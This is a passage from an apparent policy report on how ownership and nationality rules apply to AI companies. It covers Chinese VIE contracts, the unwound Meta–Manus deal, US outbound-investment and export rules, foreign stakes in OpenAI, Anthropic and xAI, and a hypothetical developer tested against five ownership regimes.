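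### How a variable interest entity works

When the e-commerce group Alibaba listed in New York in 2014, Chinese law generally allowed foreigners to own no more than half of a company licensed to run a commercial website, and barred them completely from some online businesses. Alibaba was about to sell shares to investors worldwide, so it could not safely hold the licences itself.

Alibaba's prospectus for that listing described how it got round the problem. Investors bought shares in a company registered in the Cayman Islands. That company owned ordinary subsidiaries in China, which counted as foreign. The licences belonged to separate Chinese companies, such as Zhejiang Taobao Network, whose registered owners were two of Alibaba's founders, Jack Ma and Simon Xie. Five contracts tied each licence company and its owners to one of the foreign-owned subsidiaries:

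1. Under a loan agreement, the subsidiary lent the founders money, free of interest, to put into the licence company as capital.
2. A call option let the subsidiary, or someone it named, buy the founders' shares at a low price fixed by formula, as soon as Chinese law allowed it.
3. A proxy agreement gave the founders' votes to a person whom the subsidiary chose.
4. A service agreement made the licence company pay the subsidiary fees for technical services, set high enough to transfer most of its profits.
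5. A pledge gave the subsidiary a claim on the founders' shares if they broke the other contracts.

Under these contracts, Ma and Xie were owners in little more than name. Alibaba supplied the capital, controlled the votes and received most of the profits, and they could not sell their shares to anyone else. A Thai who held shares for a foreigner on such terms would risk prosecution as a nominee.

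The term "variable interest entity" comes from American accounting. Under rules that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, a company must include another's results in its own accounts if it directs that company's main activities and has a significant share of its gains or losses, even if it owns none of its shares. Alibaba's accounts therefore included the licence companies' revenue, although its investors owned only a company with contractual claims on those companies.

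Alibaba earned most of its revenue through subsidiaries it owned, so it used the licence companies mainly to hold permits. The contracts matter more to a company whose whole business needs a licence closed to foreigners.

### When founders break the contracts

A majority shareholder in a dispute with a director can vote the director off the board, but a company that controls a business by contract has to enforce the contracts, usually through arbitration in China, against people who legally own the business and may have possession of it.

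In 2010 GigaMedia, a Taiwanese games company listed in New York, dismissed the head of its Shanghai business, T2CN, who then refused to hand over T2CN's seals and licences. Chinese banks and government offices treat a company's seal much as they would a signature, so GigaMedia could not run T2CN and had to remove it from its accounts.

The contracts may also be void. Chinachem, a Hong Kong company, had paid a mainland firm to hold shares in a Chinese bank for it. In 2012 China's Supreme People's Court held that the agreements disguised a purchase that the law did not allow. The case concerned a nominee shareholding, but the court's reasoning could also apply to VIEs.

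The best-known dispute over control by contract involved Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. He moved the payment service Alipay into a Chinese company he controlled, and in early 2011 Alibaba ended the contracts that had kept Alipay in the group. Ma argued that the central bank would not readily license a payment company under foreign control, even control by contract. Yahoo, which owned about two-fifths of Alibaba, said it had not known beforehand. A settlement that July left Alipay outside the group but gave Alibaba the right to between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was listed or sold, which partly compensated the foreign shareholders.

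Such breaches are rare, probably because founders usually have far more money in the listed company than they could gain by seizing the licence company. This incentive weakens if a founder sells out or quarrels with the other shareholders. It also does not protect investors if the government objects to the contracts.

### How Beijing has treated the device

The internet company Sina used contracts of this kind for its New York listing in 2000, and hundreds of other companies later did the same. Chinese regulators neither approved the arrangement nor stopped it. Internet companies needed foreign money at a time when Chinese banks and stock exchanges offered them little, and the state kept Chinese citizens in charge of the licences.

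A draft law in 2015 would have settled the matter with a nationality-of-control rule. It would have treated contractual control as a form of foreign investment, but a company would have counted as Chinese if Chinese nationals actually controlled it, whoever supplied its money. Alibaba would probably have qualified, while a similar company under an American parent would not have. The Foreign Investment Law that took effect in 2020 omitted the provision and did not mention variable interest entities (VIEs).

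Regulators have since dealt with VIEs sector by sector. In July 2021 the government banned foreign investors from controlling school-tutoring companies by contract, which wiped out most of the value of several companies listed in New York. In 2023 the securities regulator began requiring Chinese companies to register their overseas listings, and it has let companies with VIEs list. The government can therefore still withdraw its consent from any industry. Investors in a VIE bear that risk as well as the risk of a disloyal founder.

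### Manus moves to Singapore

Reincorporating abroad is another way for a Chinese-founded company to get foreign investment. Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports, launched in March 2025. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), reposted from the South China Morning Post.

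In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and by May the US Treasury was examining it. American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI, so Treasury had to decide whether Manus was Chinese and whether it developed the kind of AI that the rules covered. The second point was doubtful because Manus ran largely on other companies' models. That summer Manus weakened the case that it was Chinese by closing its Chinese offices, laying off staff there and moving to Singapore, where its parent reincorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) described the move as a way to bypass the American restrictions. Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

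Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation of $500 million. Although the seller was by then a Singapore company, Chinese officials opened an investigation almost at once. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

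Meta obeyed anyway, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems while Manus's founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete whatever they had created since the purchase. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal rare for such a prominent cross-border technology deal.

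Manus's founders, Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, were back in control by September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). The company's future shareholders were undecided, and there was talk that Tencent, the Chinese internet group, would become the largest.

Washington and Beijing both treated Manus as at least partly Chinese. American officials wanted to keep American money out of Chinese AI, while Chinese officials wanted to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese technology and engineers. Manus's move to Singapore weakened Treasury's case because the American test depended mostly on where a company was and who owned it. The move did not help against Beijing, which cared where the technology and the people had come from. China could also put pressure on Meta, which earns billions of dollars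 a year from Chinese advertisers, and on the founders, who are Chinese. If Tencent does take a large stake, Manus, which left China to attract American investors, may end up with a Chinese group as its main shareholder.

### American limits on investing in Chinese AI

The Treasury rules behind the Benchmark inquiry took effect on 2 January 2025. They restrict American investment abroad, whereas CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States. Investors must notify Treasury of some deals and are barred from others. US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) justified the rules on the grounds that American money brings other benefits, such as management advice, contacts and easier access to further funding.

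The rules apply to a company that develops a listed technology and counts as Chinese. A company is Chinese if it is incorporated or has its headquarters or main place of business in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It is also Chinese if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least 50 per cent of its votes, its board's voting power or its equity. The ownership test, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, treats these three measures as alternatives, so a company that gives Chinese investors low-vote shares is still Chinese if they hold 30 per cent of the votes but 55 per cent of the equity. Thailand's Foreign Business Act, by contrast, counts only capital.

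The test also covers ownership through an intermediate company. If a Chinese group owns half of a Singapore holding company, and that company owns half of an AI developer, the developer counts as Chinese even though the group is entitled to only a quarter of its profits.

Another provision applies to foreign parents that depend on a Chinese business. A company based outside China may be covered if it has shares, a board seat or contractual power over a Chinese AI developer and gets more than half its revenue from that developer. Under the definition reprinted by CustomsMobile, contractual power to direct management can take the place of shares, so the owner of a VIE could not avoid coverage by arguing that it held no shares in the Chinese company.

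An AI investment is forbidden if the system is meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors must notify Treasury of investments in other systems whose training took more than 10²³ operations.

Congress gave the programme a permanent basis on 18 December 2025 in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act covers a company that meets the 50 per cent test or is "subject to the direction or control" of China, a Chinese company or the Chinese state (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4589*). Covington (2025) expected this to be one of the most important changes in practice.

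Two exceptions in the Act particularly affect Chinese technology companies. Americans may buy shares that trade on a stock exchange, so the Act generally leaves them free to buy Alibaba's listed shares while restricting stakes in private Chinese AI companies. They may also buy a covered Chinese owner's entire interest in a business outside China, which ends Chinese ownership instead of financing it. Meta's purchase of a Singapore company was the kind of deal this policy favours, and Beijing blocked it largely because such deals end Chinese ownership.

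### The rule proposed in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Treasury published its proposal to carry out the Act. Comments close on 7 December, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The proposal is not retroactive, and the 2025 rules remain in force until the new ones replace them, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

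The proposal would drop the computing thresholds and prohibit investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, which it calls a "super intelligence system". WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) called the change significantly more restrictive than the current system of bans and notifications. Rhodium Group explained that Treasury no longer trusted a single benchmark to identify advanced models. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots and drones, so a company like Manus could not avoid the ban by arguing that it only built on other developers' models.

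Treasury would also widen the test of nationality. A company's main place of business would include the place where it carries on its main activities, even if it lists its headquarters elsewhere. The test would also cover a company if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident could direct its management through votes, contracts or other means. Rhodium Group thought the place-of-business change was probably meant to prevent another case like Manus. When Benchmark invested, Manus still had its Chinese offices and would have found it hard to deny that its main activities were there. The control test might have covered Manus even after the move, because three Chinese founders ran it.

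Treasury's present rules count shares held by Chinese citizens, but the COINS Act's definition leaves out ordinary citizens, according to a comparison by Clifford Chance (2025). The Act lets Treasury define control by a country of concern, so Treasury may be able to include them again. If it does, an engineer who left China years ago but remains a citizen could make a start-up in Singapore or London off limits to American investors simply by running it. The present rules exempt Chinese citizens who are permanent residents of the United States, but most emigrants live elsewhere.

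It is hard to judge how much investment the programme has stopped. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reported about 100 notifications in 21 months and said the department was also watching for unreported deals. The figure excludes investors who avoided China altogether.

### Export controls and the 50 per cent rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that may not receive certain American goods without a licence. BIS used to apply the restriction only to the companies named, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name. Exporters could often lawfully sell to the subsidiary if they had no reason to think the goods would go to the parent.

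On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so exporters would need a licence to supply a chip distributor owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. A smaller total does not trigger the rule, but BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign and look more closely.

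Supporters argued that the rule closed an obvious loophole. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, which represents technology firms, complained that companies would lose time "chasing ownership records", according to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*. Thea Kendler, a former senior Commerce official, pointed out that even companies with no Chinese business would have to check their customers. European airlines already struggle to trace their own shareholders, and exporters would have to trace those of other companies.

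The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. BIS first suspended it for a year from November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, then prolonged the suspension in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the same truce. The American government has thus treated an ownership rule meant to protect national security as something it can trade for Chinese concessions, much as countries bargain over airline ownership.

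BIS used a different test, the location of a company's headquarters, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does. This covers companies that a shareholding test would miss. Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, but its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch-listed investment company, and investors around the world own much of the rest. But a company can move its headquarters, as Manus did.

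### Anthropic's rule for its customers

Anthropic adopted an ownership rule of its own in September 2025, a few weeks before BIS published the Affiliates Rule. It had already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese groups could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said it would no longer serve companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another country it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law could compel such owners to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever the subsidiary was based.

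Anthropic's rule restricts who may use a model, not who may own its developer. A private company can adopt such a rule without legislation and change it quickly. But it cannot compel a customer to produce its share register, so it must rely on what customers disclose and what it can find out itself.

Anthropic's ownership threshold also differs slightly from the government's. If a Chinese company and a German company each own half of a joint venture, the Chinese stake meets the 50 per cent threshold that Treasury and BIS use, but not Anthropic's, which requires more than 50 per cent. To refuse the joint venture, Anthropic would have to rely on its broader objection to customers under Chinese control. Its percentage test also counts only corporate owners, so it would not exclude a start-up that belongs mostly to individual Chinese founders living in Singapore.

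### How a 49 per cent stake escapes

Suppose a Chinese cloud company invests $490 million in a Singapore AI developer, and founders and funds with no ties to China invest the other $510 million. The Chinese company receives 49 per cent of the shares and votes and appoints three of the seven directors. It also lends the developer $300 million, supplies all its computing power and can cancel the supply contract at a month's notice. The European Commission would probably have serious doubts about an airline with such a shareholder, because the shareholder's loans and services could give it decisive influence over the airline.

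| Rule | Ownership line | Does it cover the Singapore developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's rules in force | At least 50% of votes, board power or equity | No |
| Treasury's proposal | At least 50%, or power to direct the company | Only if the loan or supply contract amounts to power to direct it |
| BIS's Affiliates Rule (suspended) | At least 50% held by listed companies | No, even if the Chinese company is listed |
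| BIS's data centre rule | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | Probably not |
| Anthropic's customer rule | More than 50% | Not on the percentage |

Small changes in ownership can affect whether a developer counts as Chinese. If a Chinese citizen living in Paris bought another 1 per cent from the founders, the developer would become Chinese under the Treasury rules now in force, even though its directors, lender and computers had not changed.

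A lower threshold would cover more investors who have no influence, and the Chinese company could still buy a stake just below it and lend the rest. Treasury's proposed control test would cover the loan and the supply contract, but investors would lose the certainty of a fixed threshold. An American fund that wanted to invest alongside the Chinese company would need to read its contracts, which it might never be shown. The COINS Act applies to investors who had reason to know that a company was covered, so ignorance may not be a defence. Congress provided for advisory opinions, which CFIUS does not give, so an investor could describe the 49 per cent stake, the loan and the supply contract to Treasury and ask for an opinion before paying.

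## Foreign investors in frontier AI developers

No leading American AI developer is known to have a foreign shareholder with 49 per cent of the votes and three directors, as in that example. The largest known foreign stake belongs to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, which owns roughly 12 per cent of OpenAI. State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore own smaller stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The example's loans and supply contracts are more realistic, because developers need far more money and computing power than they can provide for themselves.

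### Who holds what

SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, according to Parameter's summary of an ownership table that an investor shared online in April 2026. The table valued SoftBank's stake at about $99.3 billion, or roughly 12 per cent of the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI had just raised money. The table appears to be based on public information, so its figures are estimates.

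Microsoft invested only about $13 billion, but much earlier, and the same table lists its stake at about $228 billion. A limit on foreign ownership would therefore have very different results depending on whether it counted money paid in or shares held. Thailand's Foreign Business Act counts both.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that owns 15 per cent of TikTok's American joint venture, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as the advisory newsletter Aroko points out. The Emirati technology group G42 and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The sizes of MGX's stakes are not public. If MGX received confidential reports from all three developers, it would know more about each one's plans than its two rivals did.

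More is known about Anthropic, because its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, announced that it had led a $30 billion funding round in February with the American firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). GIC also co-led the next round, in which Anthropic listed MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, as significant investors. The Business Times reported that by October GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1 per cent of the company (*Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*, 2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined Anthropic's funding rounds of September 2025 and February 2026, but the size of its stake is not public.

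Some of Anthropic's foreign shareholders are chip companies. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea invested in the same round as Temasek, and an investment arm of Taiwan's TSMC bought shares alongside the stock market listing.

Some Gulf investors put money directly into xAI. In January 2026 it raised $20 billion from a group that included MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, contributed $3 billion. Others, including the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal and a Qatari state company, had backed Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. When xAI took over Twitter's successor, X, in 2025, investors who had kept their shares became part-owners of xAI, although they had not decided to invest in an AI developer.

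SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and gave xAI's shareholders SpaceX shares in exchange. Humain had paid $3 billion for about 1.3 per cent of xAI, at a valuation of roughly $230 billion. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so Humain ended up with about 0.25 per cent of SpaceX.

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in September 2025 for about 11 per cent of its shares and a seat on its strategic committee, which advises on strategy and technology. ASML would count as a foreign owner under a French nationality rule but not under an EU-wide one. Google DeepMind began as an independent company in London but has belonged entirely to an American group since Google bought it in 2014.

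| Developer | Foreign investor | Size of stake | Board seat or similar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank | Roughly 12% | None known |
| OpenAI | MGX | Not public | None known |
| Anthropic | GIC | About 1% | None known |
| Anthropic | MGX, Temasek, Qatar Investment Authority | Not public | None known |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Humain | About 0.25% at the merger | None known |
| SpaceX (xAI) | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Not public | None known |
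| Mistral | ASML | About 11% in September 2025 | Seat on the strategic committee |

The class of shares a foreign investor holds is known in only a few cases. TSMC's shares in Anthropic carry no vote on general matters. GIC's share class is not public, but GIC probably has ordinary voting shares, because it is a financial investor and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of non-voting stock as mainly strategic business partners.

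Investors' rights to information are not public either. Large investors in private companies commonly negotiate for regular financial reports, and some get much more information. Aroko found that no frontier developer had given a sovereign investor a board seat or special control rights, but outsiders cannot see every side agreement.

### Who chooses the directors

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit organisation, owns 25.8 per cent of OpenAI, according to Parameter. A special share gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) explained. SoftBank could therefore double its holding without gaining the power to appoint a director.

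OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after making 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the change. One concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. If the directors delayed a dangerous model, they could not lawfully give weight to SoftBank's losses, though they would still know which investors the company expected to ask for money next.

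Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and a company owned by seven of the founders holds 50.1 per cent of that vote. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of those founders can decide how the company votes. Neither the trust's special share nor the founders' share gives its holder any claim on profits.

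GIC's stake in Anthropic gives it little voting power. Amazon has 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google has 13.4 per cent, all of it non-voting, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A public benefit fund has another 6.5 per cent without votes. At most 65.5 per cent of the stock is therefore in ordinary voting shares, which together have 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so the founders would win even if every ordinary shareholder voted against them. If all of GIC's 1 per cent is voting stock, it has about 0.8 per cent of the vote (49.9 ÷ 65.5).

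This could change in two ways. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), the founders' extra votes pass to ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in their voting company. Ordinary shareholders, including foreign ones, would then choose three of the seven directors, while the trust kept its majority. The non-voting stock also generally turns into ordinary shares, which carry votes, when its holder sells to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to a Gulf fund, for example, the fund would receive votes that Amazon did not have.

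Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's structure therefore protects a small group of insiders from every shareholder, American or foreign, and depends heavily on that group's judgement.

Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Before its merger with xAI, he held about 42 per cent of SpaceX's equity and 79 per cent of its votes, and he kept a majority of the votes when the company listed its shares in June 2026. SpaceX does classified work for the US government, so it must report its larger foreign shareholders, but Humain's stake is probably too small to be reported.

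Without significant voting power or a board seat, these foreign investors have no formal means of directing the developers. A large shareholder can still telephone the chief executive, who will probably take the call to keep it happy. In *‘IPO and beyond’*, Chong (2026) reports that Chris Emanuel, head of GIC's technology investment group, said the fund's partnership with Anthropic went beyond capital and that it was using its international network to help the company expand. This may amount only to useful introductions, but it gives GIC a closer relationship with Anthropic than a 1 per cent holder of most listed companies would have.

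### The next funding round

Investors have the most influence before they pay. When SoftBank agreed in spring 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI with partners, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. SoftBank had no vote that could force the restructuring, but it could make failing to restructure very expensive for OpenAI. OpenAI restructured in October. SoftBank's condition was only one of the pressures, since Microsoft and other investors also wanted the change.

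The European Commission's airline guidelines accept some conditions set before an investment and treat others as suspect. They would not settle whether SoftBank's condition for investing in OpenAI went too far. That condition concerned the company's legal form and the value of SoftBank's shares, but also the future role of the non-profit that governed OpenAI.

The hope of further investment can have a similar effect even without a written condition. In an internal memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he thought the company could raise billions of dollars from Gulf investors without giving them control. But he acknowledged that the prospect of their joining later rounds would give them some soft power over the company.

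In October 2026 SoftBank and MGX were discussing another OpenAI round of roughly $30 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). The company would be worth more than $1.4 trillion, so the new shares would be only about 2 per cent of it and would count for little against an ownership cap. But if few other investors were willing to supply $30 billion, SoftBank and MGX could ask for a great deal in return.

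Foreign investors could ask for more from a developer that would struggle to raise the money elsewhere. Anthropic is in a strong position for now. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's reading, and Zinner reported that it expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. It could therefore pay the roughly $70.7 billion of contractual commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027 without asking any particular investor for help.

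Over a longer period, Anthropic looks less independent of investors. It has committed roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and its cash would cover little more than a quarter of that. It expects to pay the rest from future revenue, but if revenue grows more slowly than expected, it will need investors again. A listed company can sell new shares to thousands of buyers, which makes it less dependent on any single fund.

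Aroko proposes watching for funding rounds that could not close without money from foreign states. This measures dependence better than the percentage a fund owns, but it may be hard to apply because companies will rarely admit that they had no other offers.

Foreign investors can also depend on the developers they fund. SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2026, largely to pay for OpenAI shares, and would lose heavily if OpenAI's value fell. It therefore has strong reasons to keep financing the company, and a threat to stop would not be very credible.

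### Landlords and suppliers

Frontier developers rent most of their computing power, and the owners of the data centres and chips may have more influence over them than shareholders do. A developer can spend several months looking for a new investor, but it may have to turn customers away the same day it loses its computers.

Most of Anthropic's suppliers are American. In November, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought non-voting shares in Anthropic in a private sale. Zinner noted that five of the seven buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which chip deliveries release payments, and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

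Google's relationship with Anthropic shows the limits of an ownership cap especially well. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's contract with Anthropic limits its stake to 15 per cent. The cap does not restrict how much computing power Anthropic may buy from Google or how much financing Google may provide. In April, Google committed up to $40 billion, with $30 billion of that conditional on Anthropic reaching certain milestones.

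SoftBank's ties to OpenAI also go beyond its shares. SB Energy, a power and data centre company in the SoftBank group, gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares later) worth an estimated $5.5 billion, according to The News International's *OpenAI receives $5.5B in SB Energy warrants ahead of SoftBank IPO* (2026). SB Energy develops sites that OpenAI needs, so SoftBank is both a shareholder in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and OpenAI has a financial interest in the supplier's success. OpenAI might find it harder to drop SB Energy for a cheaper rival, because doing so would reduce the value of its own warrants.

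The most direct foreign influence may come from data centres abroad. G42 is building a one-gigawatt centre in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It will be part of a five-gigawatt campus, the largest planned outside the United States. Humain and xAI have announced a 500-megawatt centre in Saudi Arabia.

A government can influence an AI developer that uses a data centre in its country without owning any part of the developer. It controls the power supply, building permits and visas, and its police can enter the site. Suppose OpenAI ran a tenth of its work in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati government wanted it to block certain political content. A threat to cut the power would hurt, but OpenAI could move some of the work elsewhere if it had spare capacity. If it ran half its work there, refusing would be much harder. The share of a developer's computing in one country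 is therefore a useful measure of that country's influence, but developers do not generally publish it.

The United States also has leverage in the Gulf, because data centres there need American chips and Washington can refuse to license their export. The Emirati government would risk its whole AI programme if it seized a data centre. The danger of war is harder to control. Aroko noted that drones have already struck data centres in the Gulf.

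A developer's own government can also put pressure on it. According to CEPA's article on foreign investment, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to remove limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. The US government owned no Anthropic shares, but it could shut the company out of military contracts.

### G42 and Cerebras

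G42 came under American scrutiny as an investor in Cerebras, a California company that makes unusually large chips for AI. Cerebras's 2024 prospectus showed that G42 had provided 83 per cent of the company's revenue in 2023 and 87 per cent in the first half of 2024. G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras's shares.

American officials had worried about G42's past dealings with Chinese companies such as Huawei, and that technology sold to it would end up in China. Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of the share purchase. They then changed the terms to give G42 non-voting shares and asked to withdraw the notice because they believed that CFIUS had no power to review such a purchase. Even so, it was not until March 2025 that Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment. In the meantime Cerebras had to postpone its stock market listing, which did not take place until May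 2026.

Switching G42 to non-voting shares addressed CFIUS's power to review the stake, which depends on the rights attached to it, but did much less to reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42 as a customer. G42 accounted for 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue, so if it had threatened in 2024 to stop ordering unless Cerebras designed its next chip in a certain way, Cerebras could hardly have refused, whatever shares G42 held.

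CFIUS does not publish its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell how much the share class mattered to the outcome. Private assurances may have satisfied officials. They could also rely on export controls to stop Cerebras's computers from reaching China, since shipments to the Emirates needed licences.

Under the rules for defence contractors, officials would have considered Cerebras's reliance on revenue from G42 directly and could have asked the company to find other customers. Cerebras later did so for commercial reasons, signing a contract worth more than $10 billion with OpenAI in January 2026. That contract reduced its reliance on G42 more than the change in share class had.

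### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

In the other case, the developer itself decided which foreign states could buy in. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister company had put $500 million into Anthropic before they collapsed in November 2022. The bankruptcy administrators had to sell the stake to repay FTX's customers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts it at roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic.

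Though FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, Anthropic's founders had a right to object to buyers. They ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, CNBC reported in March 2024, but did not apply the same objection to Abu Dhabi. That month FTX's administrators agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, Mubadala's ATIC Third International Investment, took about $500 million of the shares, or a little under 3 per cent of Anthropic. The administrators sold the rest within a few months for about $450 million. The two sales together raised more than twice what FTX had paid.

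Anthropic was using its own nationality rule, which distinguished between foreign countries. A fixed cap on foreign ownership could not have done that. The founders also acted faster than a government review would have, and they didn't need evidence that would stand up in court.

It is less clear what the exclusion protected. A Saudi fund with non-voting shares could not have chosen directors or blocked a decision. It might have learned more about the company than an outsider, or expected favours when Anthropic needed money again, the kind of soft power Amodei described a year later. The founders may also have worried about Anthropic's reputation, given Saudi Arabia's human rights record. These concerns would remain with a buyer from Abu Dhabi, but the Emirates had closer technology ties with Washington.

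A policy like this can also change without notice. Anthropic accepted Qatari state money in September 2025, and MGX helped lead its round in February 2026. The company can no longer enforce the old exclusion because anyone with a brokerage account, including a Saudi fund, can buy its ordinary shares on Nasdaq. American securities law generally requires a buyer to identify itself only when it passes 5 per cent of a class of voting shares.

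## Whether a nationality rule would suit frontier AI developers

Anthropic's founders can no longer choose who buys the company's shares, but a law could limit foreign holdings at every developer. No leading American developer has enough known foreign ownership to show what such a law would do, so a hypothetical developer with more foreign ownership is a useful example.

### One developer under five tests

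Larkfield is an imaginary AI developer in California with 100 million shares. Its American founders, employees and investors own 60 million of them, with one vote each. Foreigners own the other 40 million:

- a Gulf state's wealth fund has 15 million shares without votes
- a Japanese technology group has 15 million shares with votes and appoints one of the nine directors
- four unrelated foreign funds have 10 million shares with votes between them

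Larkfield's shares carry 85 million votes, and foreigners have 25 million of those, or 29.4 per cent.

| Test | What officials would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU airline rule, with Americans in place of EU nationals | Americans have 60% of the capital and 70.6% of the votes | Passes |
| US airline rule | Foreigners have 40% of the capital (limit 49%) and 29.4% of the votes (limit 25%) | Fails |
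| CFIUS | The Japanese group has a board seat but no control | No limit, but CFIUS can review the group's stake if Larkfield deals in critical technology or sensitive data |
| FOCI | The Japanese group has a right to a board seat but no control | Larkfield can do classified work under a security control agreement |
| 20% test in the 2024 TikTok law | Nobody from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owns shares | Passes |

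Larkfield fails only the airline cap, and it could fix that in an afternoon. If the Japanese group exchanged 5 million of its voting shares for non-voting ones, foreigners would hold 20 million of the 80 million votes, exactly the 25 per cent the cap allows.

No money would change hands in the exchange, and the group would still own 15 per cent of Larkfield, collect the same dividends and keep its director on the board. Its share of the votes would fall from 17.6 to 12.5 per cent, but Americans could already win any ordinary vote. CFIUS could still review the stake, because its power to do so depends on the board seat.

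The Department of Transportation might still refuse Larkfield because of how it traces ownership. Suppose 8 million of the "American" shares belong to a Californian venture fund, and one of the fund's partners is a Canadian pension fund. Under the approach that defeated Virgin America's first application, the department would normally treat the whole venture fund as foreign. Foreign votes would rise to 28 million out of 80 million, or 35 per cent. Venture funds often raise money from foreign pension funds, so the airline rule, if applied unchanged, would count a good deal of American capital as foreign.

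The results also depend on the nationality of the foreign shareholders. If the technology group and the state fund were both Chinese, Larkfield would still pass the European test, and after the exchange it would still meet the American airline cap. But Chinese investors would own 30 per cent of it, well over the limit in the TikTok law, and CFIUS would probably be much stricter.

### What a rule could protect

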